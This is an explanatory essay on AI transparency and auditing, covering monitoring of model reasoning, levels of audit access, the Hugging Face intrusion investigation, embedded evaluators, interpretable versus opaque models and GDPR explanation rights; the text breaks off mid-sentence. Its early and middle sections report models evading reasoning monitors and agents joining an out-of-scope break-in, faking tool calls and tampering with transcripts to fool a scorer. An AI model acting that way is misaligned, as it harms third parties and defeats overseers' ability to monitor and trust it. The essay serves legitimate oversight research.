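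OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the company relies partly on monitors to count violations, so that comparison is less certain when a model is harder to monitor.

OpenAI adds that it saw no evidence of Astra hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the system card's claims on this point unjustified. Caution is reasonable here, because finding no hidden messages is reassuring only if the search could have detected them.

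The cause of the decline is unclear. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) describes a report in The Information that OpenAI had developed Astra partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides its reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused but gave no details. The decline seems to have continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

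### Why incomplete text is still useful

Reasoning text can help people catch misbehaviour even if it often doesn't accurately show how the model reached its answer. OpenAI compared ways of monitoring models in 13 evaluations across 24 environments and found that reading their reasoning was far more effective than reading their outputs alone.

Investigators also relied on reasoning text after OpenAI agents taking part in a security test in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, wrote that the investigation would have been greatly hampered without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, Infobae reports. The investigators needed leads they could check against what the agents had done, and didn't need a complete account of the agents' computation.

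The reasoning text should be most informative when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing steps down. In the standard design, information moves forward through a fixed number of layers each time the model produces a token, and a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform at most 60 layers of computation in a row before it has to write a token. If a problem needs several hundred, some intermediate results have to pass through the text.

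The hints in Anthropic's study took very little computation to use, so the models didn't need to write about them. In 2025, the evaluation group METR followed up with hints that were harder to use, such as ones that required a calculation. It found that when a model couldn't use a hint without writing out steps, the text almost always showed that it had used the hint. This is good evidence that the low percentages in the original study don't apply to hard tasks.

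OpenAI's findings on Astra mostly fit this pattern. The company suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Astra can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*.

However, hard tasks become easier as models improve, and a capable model may need no written reasoning for work that would have taken an older one several pages. Financial Express reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks, at the highest reasoning settings, contained no reasoning text at all, only commands to software tools. The commands and their results may have served the same function as written steps. A monitor could still read them, but it would have to infer their purpose. Even if a hard task forces a model to put some of its reasoning in the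 text, the model might write it in a form that people can't follow.

For now, this evidence is mainly available to the providers and the investigators they let in. A customer of a closed model sees a summary at best, but she can run a version of the hint experiment. She could submit the same loan application many times with each of two postcodes and compare how often the model refuses. If the postcode makes a clear difference and the summaries never mention it, they are leaving out a cause. However, she can't tell whether the model left it out of its reasoning text or the summariser dropped it.

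## What more can an auditor find with access to the inside?

If the provider let an outside auditor read the full reasoning text, she could check whether the model or the summariser left out the postcode. But companies decide how much to show an auditor, and an audit can be anything from a week of test questions to months inside the company with access to its training data.

### Four levels of access

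*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the company lets the auditor see and do. The table gives the paper's main categories in plainer terms.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Outputs for inputs she chooses | Run test questions, write attacks by hand, compare answers |
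| Queries with output probabilities | The same, plus how likely each token was | Measure rare answers, see whether an attack is getting closer |
| Weights and internal activity | The model itself | Calculate attacks, trace circuits, train the model further |
| Documents, data and staff | Training data, code, internal test results, interviews | Trace a fault to a decision someone made |

Casper and colleagues call the second level "grey-box" and use the term for any partial view of the inside, which might also include some activations. The fourth level doesn't require the other three, because an auditor can have a company's records without being able to query its model.

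Seeing a model's output probabilities can save an auditor a lot of work. Suppose a model can give a harmful three-token answer to some prompt, and the tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8, each given the tokens before it. The whole answer has a probability of 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004, so it appears about once in 250 replies. An auditor who collects 100 replies has a 67% chance of never seeing it. If she has the probabilities, she can calculate the 0.004 directly, but she has to think of the answer first, and the model may have many other ways of saying the same thing.

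### The argument against query-only audits

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone aren't enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so her results depend on which ones she thinks of. She can't study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows her tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

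Their paper reviews other people's research and reports no new experiments. The evidence for its claims is uneven, and is strongest for those about searching for inputs that make a model fail.

Take an image classifier whose input is 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers. The auditor wants to know which way to nudge each number *x*ᵢ to increase the model's error *L*. If she can only send queries and read scores, she can change one number at a time by a small amount ε and calculate

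slope for *x*ᵢ ≈ [*L*(*x* with *x*ᵢ + ε) − *L*(*x*)] / ε

This takes 150,529 queries, and then she has to start again from the altered image. With the weights, she can get all the slopes, together called the gradient, from one backward pass through the network, the same calculation used in training. This takes about as much computation as a few queries. Some query methods need far fewer attempts, but Casper and colleagues describe many of them as indirect or inefficient versions of attacks that use the weights.

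Gradients help less with language models, because words can't be changed by small amounts. They can still be used to choose which words to swap, and researchers have used them to find apparently meaningless strings that make models misbehave. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were calculated on an open model and then tried on the closed one. This is good evidence that access to weights is valuable, although it also means that an outsider could attack GPT-4 using another model's weights instead of OpenAI's. Casper and colleagues accept that human-written prompts and other query-only attacks are competitive on language models. They want auditors to be able to use both query-only and gradient-based attacks, because a person would be very unlikely to think of the meaningless strings.

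An auditor who can train a model further may find that it still has a dangerous ability it refuses to use when queried. In experiments, researchers have almost entirely undone the safety training of large language models by training them on a small number of harmful examples. This matters if the weights could leak or if the vendor lets customers train the model. Access to training data can also reveal problems. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked.

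The claims about understanding a model's reasoning rest more on argument. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. Queries might turn up examples of pandering, but finding none wouldn't rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, though, the model would have nothing to base its pandering on. The logic is reasonable, but I expect that result would be very rare.

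A model that has just read "I am a conservative" will almost certainly encode this, whether or not it panders. Casper and colleagues also hope that thoroughly understanding a model's computation could provide evidence that a failure is absent, but they admit that nobody knows how to do this at scale. Google DeepMind's later disappointment with sparse autoencoders makes this look less achievable in the near term.

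Most of this evidence concerns single techniques. It doesn't show that a team with a deadline finds more when it has more access, since more access also gives the team more to read. A direct test would give several teams the same flawed model but different access to it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., Anthropic, 2025) describes such an experiment, in which the flaw was a goal trained into the model. The evidence weighed here doesn't include its results.

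*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least query access, because queries provide concrete evidence about the system itself and work on any kind of model. Its claim that query results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to real behaviour is too strong, because a vendor might recognise the test queries and treat them differently. The recommendation is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since query access can be necessary without being enough.

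### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what outsiders can learn from a company's records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

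The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

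OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from this improvised message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, with the full reasoning text. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they couldn't query the research model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also couldn't search the company's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data.

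| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack | Messages and transcripts |
| The attack seemed mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked | Messages and reasoning text |
| Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway | Reasoning text |
| Agents tampered with transcripts to fool the automated scorer, not people | Reasoning text |
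| About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls | Recorded actions |
| The scorer never made the check the agents were trying to evade | Knowledge of how OpenAI had set up the test |

The reasoning text showed that the agents were looking for clues about the scorer. They had worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the intended vulnerability. Without the reasoning text, the attack would have looked like a hunt for answer keys.

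Reasoning text can leave out what influenced a model, but there is some reason to trust it here. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

The investigators' findings also depended on which records they were given. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They thought the recurring word "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, and the investigators discovered that PHASEONE was the name of an agent, one of the main organisers. To check the larger set for gaps, they took 100 messages at random and looked in the set for the agent that had written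 each one. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity.

Even then, the investigators had far more material than three people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the attack. The copies produced well over a thousand pages, with errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. One copy described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face repository without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying but weren't confident that they would have caught it.

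The agreed scope left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR has called for a full investigation that would cover both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

### Showing the inside without publishing it

Companies worry that auditors will leak their weights or methods. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can study a model without taking a copy away.

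With remote access, the weights stay on the company's servers and the auditor sends in programs to run on them. She might develop her tests on a mock model first, then submit them for the real one. The company has to be careful about what the programs return, because the results can reveal the weights. If she knows that a neuron's activation was 0.5, and the system reports that activation multiplied by a secret weight as 0.15, she can divide to find that the weight is 0.3. With enough such results, she could rebuild part of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over requests like this, and say that how to design a secure and flexible interface is an open problem.

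An auditor can work with the weights directly in a secure room at the company and leave without them, which avoids much of the risk of a leak. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement with the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements and professional rules can cover what the auditor remembers. They point out that employees also know company secrets, and that AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

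This is a good answer to the fear of stolen weights, but it helps less with publishing findings, because the facts that explain a risk may also be trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of reasoning text. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

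Access also takes money and staff time. OpenAI provided about $400,000 of computing for the six days, free of charge. A commenter on the older forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* recalls that METR's earlier work with Anthropic was difficult because the company kept rebuilding its systems while METR needed the model to stay available. The commenter proposes that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should also have access. If auditors used the tools that employees already have, the company would not need to build a separate service, though someone would still have to answer the auditors' questions.

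### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). They could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds its models.

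In September, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. Anthropic said at the time that it had not yet settled what evaluators could see or how they would report, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists the tasks OpenAI set out, along with limits reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

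| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
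| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, especially during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says assessors will get source code, training data, monitoring records and unfinished versions of models where their work requires them, which is far more than query access. METR can set its own priorities within the run it is studying, which it couldn't do in the July investigation because the seven questions were fixed.

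Assessors also have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of assessors but says, correctly on the published terms, that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

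The approved list could matter a great deal, because an assessor has to know what to request, and a worried employee may be the only person who can tell her. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

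### Auditors who need to be invited back

Refusing a fee doesn't make an auditor independent, because she may lose her access to a company if she embarrasses it. METR took no payment for the July investigation, but Wijk and colleagues write that they were conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. This affected their judgement about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their candour about this makes the report easier to trust.

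Commercial ties make the problem worse. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators asking for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, the letter also says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture's joint group with Anthropic seems to violate that condition.

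The main dispute has been over who controls publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' sources said that both companies were still seeking strict control as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

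Apollo's terms with OpenAI let OpenAI ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Readers would then know that evidence was missing, but not what it was.

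## Does an opaque model buy accuracy, and is that enough to justify it?

Companies and outside auditors would have less to negotiate over if the companies used models that anyone could read. A common objection is that readable models are less accurate, which is true for language and images. But for decisions based on a short list of recorded facts, such as a defendant's age and past arrests, the gap in accuracy is often small and sometimes absent.

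### Rudin's argument

The best-known case for interpretable models is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) by Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist who also led the attempt to reconstruct COMPAS from its scores. Rudin argues that explanations of a black box are not faithful to it, and that interpretable models are often just as accurate on structured data (tables with meaningful columns, such as age). She concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones.

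Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the same model, and nobody would need the original. If a simpler model used as an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, she says, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. The real share could be higher, because two models can give the same answer for different reasons. In her example, a black box predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Race is correlated with both, so a second model could imitate the predictions using race and wrongly tell a defendant that he was rated high-risk because he is black.

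This argument is convincing for methods that imitate a model, such as LIME. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. If a lender resubmits an application with one fewer missed payment and the model accepts it, then "you would have been accepted with one fewer missed payment" is true of that model. Rudin objects that such statements don't help an official weigh facts that weren't in the model's input, and that the smallest change differs from person to person. Those are good reasons to want more than this kind of explanation, but the explanation is still faithful to the model.

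Her premise about accuracy is an empirical claim, and researchers have tested it most thoroughly on predictions of who will be arrested again.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's Florida records to build short lists of rules that predict a new arrest within two years. Rudin is one of the co-authors. A typical list reads:

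1. If the defendant is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if he or she is 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if there are more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

People could have written these rules by hand, but a program called CORELS chose them by minimising

share of cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

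With λ at 0.005, an extra rule must reduce the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. CORELS discards whole groups of lists once it proves that none can beat the best list so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no other list built from the same conditions does better by this measure on the training data.

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared COMPAS with people. They recruited 400 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants, so that 20 workers judged each of 1,000 defendants. Dressel and Farid also fitted simple formulas to the full set of 7,214 records, including one that used only age and number of previous convictions.

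| Alternative to COMPAS | Cases | Its accuracy | Accuracy of COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lay person, on average | 1,000 | 62.1% | 65.2% |
| Majority vote of 20 lay people | 1,000 | 67.0% | 65.2% |
| Formula with seven facts | 7,214 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Formula with two facts | 7,214 | 67% | 65.4% |
| Short rule lists | Ten test sets | 66.5% | 66.0% |

The differences between COMPAS and the formulas or rule lists are too small to matter. The rule lists' accuracy varied by about two percentage points from one test set to another, which is four times their lead over COMPAS. Barenstein also found a mistake in ProPublica's two-year data, which makes the exact percentages less reliable.

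A list with three inputs is also less prone to clerical mistakes. Rudin supposes that staff mistype 1% of answers. With 130 answers, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. With three answers, it is 3%. Rudin and her colleagues count at most 26 answers that affect the violence score. If only those 26 count, the chance of an error that affects the score is 23%.

These results are weaker evidence about complex models than they appear. Rudin herself points out that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that secrecy brought no gain in accuracy. Angelino and colleagues tested complexity better in another experiment, where they ran eight other algorithms on the same data. These included a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and is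 hard to read. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

Nobody predicts these arrests well, though. In the sample of 1,000 defendants, 48% were arrested again, so predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right 52% of the time. Farid thinks COMPAS has reached a limit on its accuracy, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). If the records contain little more predictive information, complexity won't make a model more accurate, though it might with richer data.

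### What the critics found

In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argue that the study made the task easier for the lay people. These participants saw only facts known to predict crime, while a judge also has to deal with victims' statements, family history and much else. They learned after every answer whether they had been right, and got a $5 bonus if they were right more than 65% of the time. Holsinger and colleagues add that COMPAS did beat individual lay people by a statistically significant margin.

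Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested these objections with 645 participants and four sets of records. Under the original conditions, they nearly reproduced the original result, with people 64% accurate, COMPAS 65% and their own simple formula 68%. But when they asked about violent crime, which only 11% of defendants went on to commit, COMPAS and the formula were right 89% of the time, while people were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent crime would also have scored 89%, so the gap mainly shows that people overestimate rare risks.

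Lin and colleagues' test of ranking is more informative. People and a formula each used ten more facts about each offender, such as employment and drug use, to pick the riskier half of the group. In one state, the formula's half contained 80% of those who later returned to prison, while the half that people picked contained 58%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model's probabilities are right. If they are, about 70% of the defendants given a 70% chance of arrest will be arrested. Bansak (2019), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, treated the share of the 20 workers who predicted an arrest as a probability and found that the crowd was overconfident. A simple formula gave more reliable probabilities, and a more complex model made of many small decision trees did slightly better.

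Most of this criticism concerns the lay people, not the simple formulas. Dressel and Farid's study therefore gives little support for replacing statistics with human judgement, but it is still a good reason to ask what a court gains by licensing a secret model. Rudin thinks sellers profit from the secrecy because they could not charge much for a list of three rules.

### Other kinds of table

*Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a 2022 review, also finds that simple and complex models predict reoffending about equally well. Elsewhere the evidence is more mixed. Much of it concerns generalised additive models, which give each fact its own curve and add up the results:

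score = *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

For example, a reader can plot *f*₁ to see how the score changes with age. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes these models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. But the models do worse when the effect of one fact depends on several others. In the earlier loan example, having both a missed payment and a new job added 30 points more than the two did separately. A sum of separate curves can't produce those 30 extra points. Researchers can add a term *f*₁₂(*x*₁, *x*₂) for the pair and still draw it as a contour map.

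The maps can be hard to read, however. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the usual methods draw contours too irregular to check against expert knowledge, so he restricts each map to a single smooth hill. On six datasets, his models were about as accurate as ordinary additive models and came close to those with unrestricted maps. So there can be a trade-off between accuracy and readability even among models that researchers call "glass boxes".

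Other recent results are less favourable to Rudin. In *XNNTab* (2025), a new kind of neural network beat standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, though its designers had an interest in beating the older models. They say the network is also interpretable because it uses sparse autoencoders to turn its internal activity into readable features, but Google DeepMind's experience with autoencoders is a reason to check that claim. Also in 2025, Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a large neural network trained on artificial tables, outperformed the best tree-based methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows.

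Rudin's claim that interpretable models often match opaque ones on structured data holds up, but a buyer can't assume it for a particular task. It would help to adopt her proposal that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A seller could put little effort into this comparison, but critics with the data could expose that by building a better interpretable model. She also suggests a stricter rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.

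### Why the result stops at language and images

The columns of a table already mean something. Somebody decided that "number of previous convictions" was worth recording, so much of the interpretation was done before the model received the data. Individual pixels don't have this kind of meaning. If a dog moves slightly to the left in a photograph, the brightness of thousands of pixels changes but the answer should not. A curve for each pixel is therefore useless, and a model has to build its own features from combinations of pixels.

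A single word carries more meaning than a single pixel, which is why Burrell's spam filter could work by adding up the weights of the words in an email. But a model that only counts words can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". No one has produced a rule list or an additive model that can hold a conversation, translate a contract or write software nearly as well as a large neural network.

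Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, but thinks researchers can build some kinds of interpretability into a network without losing accuracy. Her group has worked on networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training images. A user can see, for example, that the network matched a bird's wing to a wing in a training image. But an ordinary deep network still computes how similar the wings are, so the user can't see how the network made the match.

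A company therefore can't replace a chatbot with a readable model, but it can avoid using a chatbot for jobs that don't need one. If a lender gives a language model a table of incomes and missed payments and asks it whom to refuse, Rudin's argument applies in full, because an additive model could do the same job.

### Is a good track record enough?

Rudin's argument doesn't settle which model to use when the opaque one is more accurate. The philosopher Alex John London argued in a 2019 article on medical AI that accuracy should come first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London thinks they were right to use both drugs because they worked. He adds that medical theories are often incomplete or mistaken, so demanding explanations may favour a plausible story over a tested result.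 He wants evidence that a model is accurate for a specified use.

Durán and Formanek made a more general argument in 2018, about computer simulations. They accept Humphreys's point that no person can follow all the steps, but argue that people can reasonably trust a process that usually gets things right. Evidence of reliability can come from tests against known results, checks that small changes in the assumptions don't greatly change the output, the program's past successes and failures, and expert judgement. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports a stronger claim by Watson and colleagues, that doctors are obliged to use whatever gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

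London and Rudin disagree less than it seems. Rudin's stricter rule applies only when an interpretable model performs equally well, and in that case London has no reason to prefer the opaque one. If an opaque test found 90 of every 100 cancers and a readable one found 85, most patients would surely choose the opaque test. Rudin says that in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. But much of that work used structured data, where a black box is least likely to be needed.

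A track record is harder to rely on when conditions change. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a model that seemed good at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays until researchers tried it at other sites, where its performance fell sharply. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that an intensive care unit used for its sickest patients. London could answer that the fault was exposed by testing, the kind of evidence he asks for. But a hospital considering the model needs to know whether it will fail there too, and that depends on what the model relies on. Without knowing this, the hospital would have to run its own trial and repeat it whenever it replaced a scanner. Aspirin is easier to trust because the tablet stays the same and people's bodies don't differ much between hospitals.

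A model can also be accurate on past records and still be dangerous to use. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from pneumonia records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because hospitals had given asthma patients intensive care. More testing on similar records would have confirmed the pattern, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed that care. Researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule. A randomised trial might also have caught it because, unlike a test on old records, a trial measures what happens to patients when doctors act on the predictions.

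Showing that a model is reliable also doesn't give reasons to someone who asks for them. A patient who takes aspirin wants the pain to stop, so a good record in trials is most of what she needs to know. But Loomis wanted to know whether his sex had raised his score, and he couldn't learn that from COMPAS being right about two-thirds of the time. Durán and Formanek's theory concerns when a scientist may believe a result, not what a court owes a defendant. London's examples come from medicine, where doctor and patient usually want the same outcome.

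Markus and colleagues recommend a position close to London's for health care. They write that the benefits of explainability have yet to be proven in practice, and suggest that developers also report the quality of their data and test models at other sites. They think explanations may not be worth providing once a model has performed well enough.

### Human experts are partly opaque too

A radiologist who spots a tumour at a glance may be unable to explain how they recognised it. People who do give reasons are sometimes wrong about them. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality. Their explanation resembles Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when it added 36 and 59. A rule that banned every decision-maker who couldn't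 accurately report why they made a decision would ban judges and doctors as well as neural networks.

Still, people can question an expert in ways they can't question a secret score. A lawyer can cross-examine a doctor about a fact the doctor overlooked, and the doctor can change her mind. She can also lose her licence. In other ways, a model is easier to examine. An auditor with query access can submit the same case with only the defendant's sex changed, which nobody can do with a judge who remembers the first hearing. Judges also rarely find out whether their predictions came true, and a lack of feedback hurt Lin and colleagues' participants more than anything else did.

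The comparison with experts is therefore a fair objection to demanding perfect explanations from software, but it does little to excuse a vendor that blocks the tests that would make its software easier to check than a person.

### Do people use a transparent model better?

Rudin expects interpretable models to help people notice mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

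In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-fact model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better, on average, if they had accepted the model's price instead of adjusting it.

The researchers then showed participants a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see that weight corrected the price less than people who couldn't, even though they should have had the best chance of noticing the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, produced the same result.

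Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those shown its weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

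The participants were online workers doing an unfamiliar task for a few dollars, whereas a loan officer who used the same formula for years might learn its weaknesses. But later studies suggest that expertise does not fully protect people from a model's errors. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with the help of a deliberately biased model, which lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Both studies used explanations of opaque models, so they are better evidence against post-hoc explanations than against readable models.

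These experiments give reason to doubt that a clerk will catch a model's errors just because its formula is on the screen. Having the clerk make an estimate first and flagging unusual cases seem to help more. The experiments don't test whether a published formula helps people outside the office. Loomis's lawyer had one client and a strong reason to look for a mistake, while a clerk may have dozens of files to finish by the end of the day.

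Even a lawyer with the formula can misread it. *No silver bullet* argues that people can't reliably find correct explanations without unnecessary conditions just by inspecting an interpretable model. Suppose the rule list above scores a 19-year-old man with five earlier offences. The first rule applies to him, so his lawyer might conclude that his age and sex decided the prediction. But the third rule would have produced the same prediction for a 40-year-old woman with the same record. For rule lists and decision trees, software can quickly find an explanation with no unnecessary conditions, such as "more than three earlier offences", which the lawyer can then check against the four lines of the list.

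## Who has a legal right to see how a closed system works?

A lawyer can check a prediction against a four-line rule list only if she can see the list. Whether the law requires a company to show it depends on who is asking. Regulators can demand the most information, but they must usually keep it confidential. In the European Union, a person whom software has turned down can demand an explanation, but not normally the formula or the code. Business customers will not get most of their new rights until December 2027, and the public mainly gets summaries that the companies write.

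### The person the decision is about

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. It must also tell people that it decides this way, and Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

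Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. It mentions an "explanation of the decision reached" only in its preamble, which isn't binding. It was also unclear which company had to inform the person affected when one calculated a score and another acted on it.

The CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, settled the second question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which facts it used and how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On that view nobody owed OQ an answer, because SCHUFA hadn't made the decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated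 the score.

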